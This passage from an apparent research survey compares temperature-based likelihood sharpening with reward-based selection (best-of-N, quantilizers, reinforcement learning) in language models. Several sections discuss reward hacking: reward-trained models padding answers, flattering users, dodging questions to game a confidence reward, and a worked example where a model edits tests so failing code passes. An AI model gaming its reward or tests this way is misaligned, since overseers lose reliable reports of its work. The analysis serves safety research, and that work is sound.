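$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence from the starting model, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the second term, more selection can't raise the limit. Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons and *N* up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log *M*, although log *M* itself fit almost as well.

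The formula gives a rough guide to choosing *q*. The KL divergence of a quantilizer is at most log(1/*q*), so there is little reason to make *q* much smaller than 1/(*pM*), which is about 1/300 with 300,000 comparisons and *p* = 0.001. More data raises the limit slowly. If *p* were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 37%.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the decline to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. The paper states a theorem that, as *N* increases, true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. It states this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too strong a claim.

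For example, suppose responses are good if their score falls between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-*N* then picks a good response 30% of the time at *N* = 1, 39% at *N* = 2, 3% at *N* = 30 and 63% at *N* = 1,000, so the rate rises, falls and rises again, with two turning points. The conclusion does hold for best-of-*N* if true quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it. A second turning point matters in practice because Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to choose *N*.

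Developers can also change the selection rule. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant of best-of-*N* that provably avoids reward hacking, but notes that the variant may be too conservative in practice.

### How gaming changes with *q*

In the three simulated tasks described earlier, quantilizers beat the reward-maximizing agent but did not always beat plain imitation. Carey tested them with *q* values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The explicit reward rose as *q* fell in driving and hopping, but showed no clear trend in pinball.

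True hopping performance improved substantially at *q* = 0.01 but little at larger values. The maximizing agent fell over, so if stronger selection leads to gaming of the reward, it does so somewhere beyond the best 1% of human attempts. Among those attempts, leaning further forward went with better hopping. The explicit reward was therefore a useful guide within the range of human behaviour but a bad one outside it, which is the situation quantilizers are meant for.

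The experiments provide less evidence about very small *q* because there were few human attempts to learn from. Carey had 901 for driving, 3,835 for hopping and 380 for pinball, so the best 1% was about 9, 38 and 4 attempts. A program that learns pinball from four attempts may play badly without gaming anything. This could help explain why the task that met the theorem's conditions didn't give the best results.

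### How different are the failures?

Both kinds of selection can exploit errors in the score. People don't leave long sentences untranslated, so a model that gives a blank translation too much probability misestimates what people write, and exact search finds that error. Similarly, a reward model that overrates long answers misestimates what people want, and best-of-*N* finds that error.

Selecting for a reward, like selecting by likelihood, can produce repetition and near-blank answers. The program that circled for points in CoastRunners and the one that trapped the ball in pinball both repeated themselves because repetition was rewarded. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a model that had to state its confidence in its answers. When a second stage of training rewarded only the confidence statements, the model began to reply that it needed more context, with a stated confidence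 of 0.003. Such a reply is sure to be wrong, so the right confidence is easy to state.

One difference that does seem to hold up is that failures are harder to notice when the score comes from a judge. Selection then favours whatever the judge overrates, so the answers look better than they are. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, agreeing with the user and made-up reasoning as strategies that raise the reward without improving the answer. Selecting by likelihood can produce a blank page or a loop, which is obviously bad, so a developer will probably notice it and raise the temperature.

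Conventional mistakes are harder to notice because a wrong answer that many people would give can look reasonable. Likelihood sharpening makes such answers more common, even though it uses no judge that the model could fool. He et al. trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with average log-likelihood as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer that greedy decoding already gave, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the greedy answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

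But strengthening a wrong answer to one problem doesn't necessarily make a model worse elsewhere. He and colleagues also trained models on single problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. The models went from wrong to right on two problems they had not trained on.

### When the harmful output is the likely one

The experiments above mostly measure accuracy, repetition and reward, so they don't show how temperature affects harmful or biased behaviour. But lowering the temperature makes common choices more common, so it should strengthen common stereotypes. If people who write stories about a nurse make the nurse a woman 80% of the time, a model that imitates them will do so 94% of the time at *T* = 0.5 and always with greedy decoding.

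With harmful answers, a lower temperature can help in some contexts and hurt in others. Suppose that in 90% of conversations an imitator gives a harmful answer 3% of the time, and in the other 10% it does so 60% of the time. If each answer is a single choice between a harmful and a harmless option, the results are:

| Share of harmful answers | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |
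| Risky conversations | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| All conversations | 8.7% | 7.0% | 10% |

The overall rate of harm falls and then rises, while the risky conversations get steadily worse. A test at one low temperature, or with only ordinary prompts, could therefore mislead. Testers would need to report results separately for contexts where harm is rare and those where it is common.

Context can also make a dangerous action the normal one. An imitator of system administrators might be working on a server that is almost out of disk space. It has already deleted several old folders, and 90% of administrators in that position would now delete the backups too. Greedy decoding always deletes them. Its density ratio is only 1.11, so by Taylor's bound its expected harm is at most 1.11 times the administrators' own, but that is already high because most of them would make the same mistake.

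A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks actions by free disk space would probably delete the backups as well. If its utility function also counted whether lost files could be recovered, it could choose from the 10% of actions that keep the backups. Likelihood sharpening can't favor those actions unless the context makes keeping the backups the more common response.

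## Does the distinction survive training on rewards?

Most language models in everyday use are further trained on rewards, so their probabilities depend partly on which outputs scored well. Lowering the temperature of such a model therefore selects partly for reward. How strongly it does so depends on how the training changed the model, and researchers disagree about how it does.

### Lowering the temperature after reward training

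When developers train an imitator *p* on a reward *r* with a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible result is a distribution proportional to *p*(*x*)e^(*r*(*x*)/β), as derived earlier. Sharpening whole outputs raises this to the power α:

$$\pi_\alpha(x) \;\propto\; p(x)^{\alpha}\, e^{\alpha r(x)/\beta}$$

The exponent applies to both factors, so sharpening now favours outputs with a high reward as well as outputs that people were likely to write. A developer would get the same distribution by sharpening the imitator and then training it with a weaker penalty, β/α.

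Suppose two answers are equally likely under the imitator, and *r*/β is higher by 1 for one of them. After training, the one with the higher reward has a probability of 73% and the other has 27%. Halving the temperature changes the split to 88% and 12%. Halving the temperature of the original imitator would have left both answers at 50%.

If the imitator makes the worse answer much more likely than the better one, a lower temperature can still reduce the expected reward. In the second row of this table, the better answer has the same advantage in reward but only a 20% chance under the imitator.

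| Chance of the better answer | Imitator | After training | After training, at *T* = 0.5 | After training with half the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at first | 50% | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| Less likely at first | 20% | 40% | 32% | 65% |

In the second row, training makes the better answer more likely, but still less likely than the worse one, so sharpening increases the worse answer's lead. Halving the penalty increases only the reward's influence, and the better answer becomes the more likely of the two.

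The five actions from earlier sections show how much the effect of temperature can differ. Here the reward for each action is its utility (3, 5, 2, 8 and 10 for A to E), and β is 2.

| | Expected utility | Average log-likelihood under the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 4.15 | −1.42 |
| Imitator at *T* = 0.5 | 3.55 | −1.19 |
| Reward-trained model | 7.64 | −2.27 |
| Reward-trained model at *T* = 0.5 | 8.66 | −2.56 |

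Lowering the imitator's temperature makes its choices more typical of people and less useful. For the reward-trained model, a lower temperature makes them more useful and less typical. The covariance identity explains the change. The trained model's log-likelihood is log *p* + *r*/β plus a constant, so the average reward changes with α at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\alpha(r, \log p) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(r)}{\beta}$$

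The first term is the old effect of likelihood and can be negative, but the second term is never negative. For the five actions at α = 1, the terms are about −1.8 and +3.3, so the reward term outweighs the likelihood term.

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, prove that in a large sample of text from such a model, the average of log *p* plus the average of *r*/β is almost certainly close to a constant. Samples with a higher average reward are therefore less likely under the original model. They also found this trade-off in openly available models trained on human preferences, and used sampling methods to choose the balance between reward and likelihood.

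### How closely real training follows the formula

The formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. It also applies to complete outputs, while ordinary temperature adjusts probabilities one token at a time. Ji and colleagues show that the two kinds of sharpening are the same at the last token of an output, so the percentages above are exact for a one-token answer. For longer answers, applying temperature to each token gives different results from the formula, as it does for an imitator.

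Many developers also leave out the KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several recent projects that did so. With β = 0, the objective is only to maximize reward, and if many outputs share the highest reward, the formula doesn't determine how often the model should produce each one.

A penalty that is tiny but not zero does determine this, and the answer is a quantilizer. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As β approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear and the correct ones keep their original proportions:

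$$\pi(x) \;\to\; \frac{p(x)}{P(\text{correct})} \quad \text{for correct } x, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

This is Taylor's formula with *q* equal to the imitator's chance of being correct. If the imitator is right 5% of the time, the ideal trained model is a 0.05-quantilizer that ranks answers by correctness. Lowering its temperature would shift probability toward the correct answers that were already most likely, without changing its accuracy.

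Real training falls well short of this ideal, in which the model would answer correctly on the first attempt whenever the imitator had any chance of doing so. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. For every algorithm, the share of problems the original model solved at least once in 256 attempts was more than 40 percentage points higher than the share the trained model solved in one attempt.

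Yue and colleagues also found that adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. This was unexpected, because the penalty should have preserved more of the original model's variety. The formula is therefore a more reliable guide to what the objective favours than to the model that training produces.

### Adjusting the penalty without retraining

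A developer who has both the original model and the trained one can strengthen the reward without sharpening the original probabilities. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the fact that the ratio of the trained model's probability to the original's reveals the reward, apart from a constant. Raising that ratio to a power λ gives

$$\pi_\lambda(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}\right)^{\lambda} \;\propto\; p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)/\beta}$$

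This is the distribution that training with a penalty of β/λ would ideally produce. Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 gives the last column of the table of two answers. Changing the temperature instead would also raise *p*(*x*) to a power.

Liu and colleagues apply the rule one token at a time. For each possible next token, their program adds λ times the trained model's score to (1 − λ) times the original's, then converts the combined scores into probabilities. This again only approximates the rule for whole outputs, and it doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids running two models by training a single one to match the mixture.

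When Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and strongly advised against it at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but the text began to lose coherence. Increasing the weight on a reward at decoding time can therefore degrade the text, much as stronger selection can in training.

### When the reward measures typicality

So far the reward has entered the model's likelihoods. Likelihood can also enter the reward, if the people who judge responses prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the learned reward as true quality plus a weight *w* times the log-likelihood under the original model:

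$$r(x) = r_{\text{true}}(x) + w \log p(x)$$

Substituting this into *p*(*x*)e^(*r*(*x*)/β) turns the second term into an extra power of *p*:

$$\pi(x) \;\propto\; p(x)^{1 + w/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x)/\beta}$$

If *w* is positive, training sharpens the imitator's distribution even without a change in temperature. Among responses of equal true quality, such as equally good jokes about coffee, the result is exactly the power distribution with α = 1 + *w*/β. With *w* = 0.1 and β = 0.2, α is 1.5. Sampling whole outputs at half the temperature would then double α to 3.

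Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for this preference in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the likelier response got the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted weight was 0.57 using likelihoods from one large base model and 0.65 using those from another, both clearly above zero.

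The size of the effect is less certain, because the fit used average log-likelihood per token while the derivation uses the total. For a response of *n* tokens, a weight of *w* on the average equals a weight of *w*/*n* on the total. With *w* = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives α = 6.7 if the weight applies to the total, but only about 1.03 for a 200-token response if it applies to the average. Some of the preference may also be justified, since a familiar explanation can be easier to follow than an equally correct but unusual one.

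Models often lose variety after training, but not always. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match. It also reports that the stage with the largest loss differs between model families. In some families that stage is training on example responses, which comes before any training on preferences, so typicality in the reward can't be the only cause.

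Where the loss is severe, raising the temperature may not reverse it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options picked the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases the favourite led by more than 14 natural-log units. A lead of 14 units means odds of about 1.2 million to 1, and a temperature of 2 would only reduce them to about 1,100 to 1.

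Changing the prompt can work better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several responses, each with a probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states this way, its stated probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text. Much of what the imitator learned about the range of human answers evidently survives in the trained model, even if ordinary sampling rarely shows it.

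The method also works for people who can't change the sampler. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set any temperature, but the developer of a hosted model decides whether users can set it and within what range.

### Does reinforcement learning mostly sharpen the imitator?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is mostly sharpening. If they are right, the reward may have changed the model less than the formula suggests. But they use "sharpening" for two claims. One is that training only makes the model more likely to give answers it could already give. The other is that training favours answers *because* the original model gave them high probability. A quantilizer fits only the first description, since it chooses among existing options by their results.

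The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Yue and colleagues compared original and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as *k* grew. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

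Later experiments showed the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

This is good evidence for the first claim, at least for those models and training methods. A perfect quantilizer that ranked answers by correctness would also solve no problems that the original model couldn't, but it could still solve all the problems that the original could, so the fall in pass@*k* needs another explanation. Tomihari and Sato cite work that attributes the fall to a bias in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, which reinforces likely answers more than rare correct ones. Such a bias would be likelihood sharpening in the second sense.

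Karan and Du measured how likely answers to MATH500 problems were under Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared answers from plain sampling, power sampling and a reward-trained version of the model. Power sampling gave more likely answers than plain sampling, but their likelihoods varied fairly widely. The reward-trained model's answers clustered more tightly at the highest likelihoods. Yue and colleagues found something similar for two competition problems.

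These comparisons fit the second claim but don't establish it. On such problems, correct answers tend to be more likely than incorrect ones, so training that selected only for correctness would also produce more likely answers. A better test would use problems where the more likely answers are incorrect.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and got right afterward. When its answers were sampled instead, the original model was right 23.5% of the time and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. The paper takes this as evidence that training mainly brings out existing ability. It is also evidence against pure likelihood sharpening, because the original model's greedy answer to each problem was wrong and training selected correct answers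 that were less common.

In a second test, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning by changing how the original model, Qwen3-4B-Base, generates text. They used 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. In one method, the original model wrote the text except where it and the model trained with reinforcement learning disagreed about the most likely next token. At those positions, about 4% of the total, the program used the trained model's choice.

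| Method | Problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% |
| Original model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the original model's top token where the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top token where the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative, because they show that the original model's likelihoods didn't supply what training had added at the few positions where the models disagree. Lowering the original model's temperature at those positions makes its most likely token even more likely, but recovers much less of the gain than using the trained model's choice. Power sampling gave no consistent improvement over greedy decoding on AIME, though it did help on the easier MATH500.

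Mittal and colleagues ran the same training program with likelihood as the reward in some runs and correctness in others. Both rewards improved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at first. Training on likelihood raised its MATH500 score to a peak of 63.5%, but the score then collapsed to 19.6% as its answers became too short, while training on correctness ended at 66.9%. On harder problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, power sampling did worse than plain sampling, and training on correctness did best. Adding some sharpening to the correctness objective occasionally gave a slight improvement.

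Raising the temperature is another check. If training had only sharpened the original distribution, a higher temperature should roughly restore it. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable as the original's, and pass@*k* improved slightly but stayed below the original model's. Training had therefore changed which answers the model gives, as well as how concentrated they are. (Tempering tokens wouldn't exactly undo whole-output sharpening, so this check is a rough one.)

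There is also evidence against the first claim. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information over many steps. The model's best score among *k* attempts improved at every value of *k* tested, and it began to solve some problems it had always failed before. Mittal and colleagues found that training on correctness also improved pass@*k*.

Whether training extends a model's existing ability seems to depend on the problems. If a model never solves a problem during training, it gets no reward to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that outside structure, such as a suitable sequence of problems, can overcome this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that training sharpens selection where the model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of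 its ability.

The experiments in which reinforcement learning failed to expand ability used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems. The evidence against the second claim is stronger because it comes from several kinds of experiment. Reinforcement learning favours likely answers, sometimes too much, but it also selects for results in a way that likelihood sharpening can't reproduce.

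### Which claims about imitators no longer hold

Training on rewards matters most for the claim that low temperature suppresses rare harms. Suppose one programmer in a thousand would edit the tests to make a failing program pass. Suppose also that the reward counts only passed tests and gives this trick an advantage of 7.5 in *r*/β.

| Chance of editing the tests | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
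| Imitator | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| Reward-trained model | 64% | 77% | 100% |

The trick is rare among people but common in the trained model, so sharpening makes it more common still. Quantilizers were meant to limit this danger.

Taylor's bound still applies to the sampling step, but it is less reassuring. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes the trick only 1.19 times as frequent as it is in the reward-trained model. The trick is then 766 times as frequent as it is among people, and nearly all of that increase comes from the training.

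Training can also make a low temperature safer. If a model has learned to refuse a dangerous request 90% of the time, and we treat refusing or complying as a single choice, a temperature of 0.5 raises the refusal rate to 98.8%. A model that imitates people who usually comply would instead comply more often. The effect on safety depends on what the model learned from the reward, so tests of an imitator at low temperature are a poor guide to how a model trained from it will behave.

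The claim that sharpening ignores results also needs qualifying. The trained model's likelihoods reflect which outputs scored well during training, so a lower temperature selects for whatever the reward measured. But the sampler still doesn't evaluate the results of the current choice. Like the imitator in the earlier bridge example, a model rewarded for fast journeys will choose a route over a bridge that closed after its training, unless the context mentions the closure.

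A developer who wants Taylor's guarantee for a reward-trained model can keep a copy of the original imitator as the base distribution. The trained model, or a separate reward model, could then rank the imitator's proposals. The guarantee would hold however inaccurate the ranking was, but the system could no longer use answers that only the trained model would propose.
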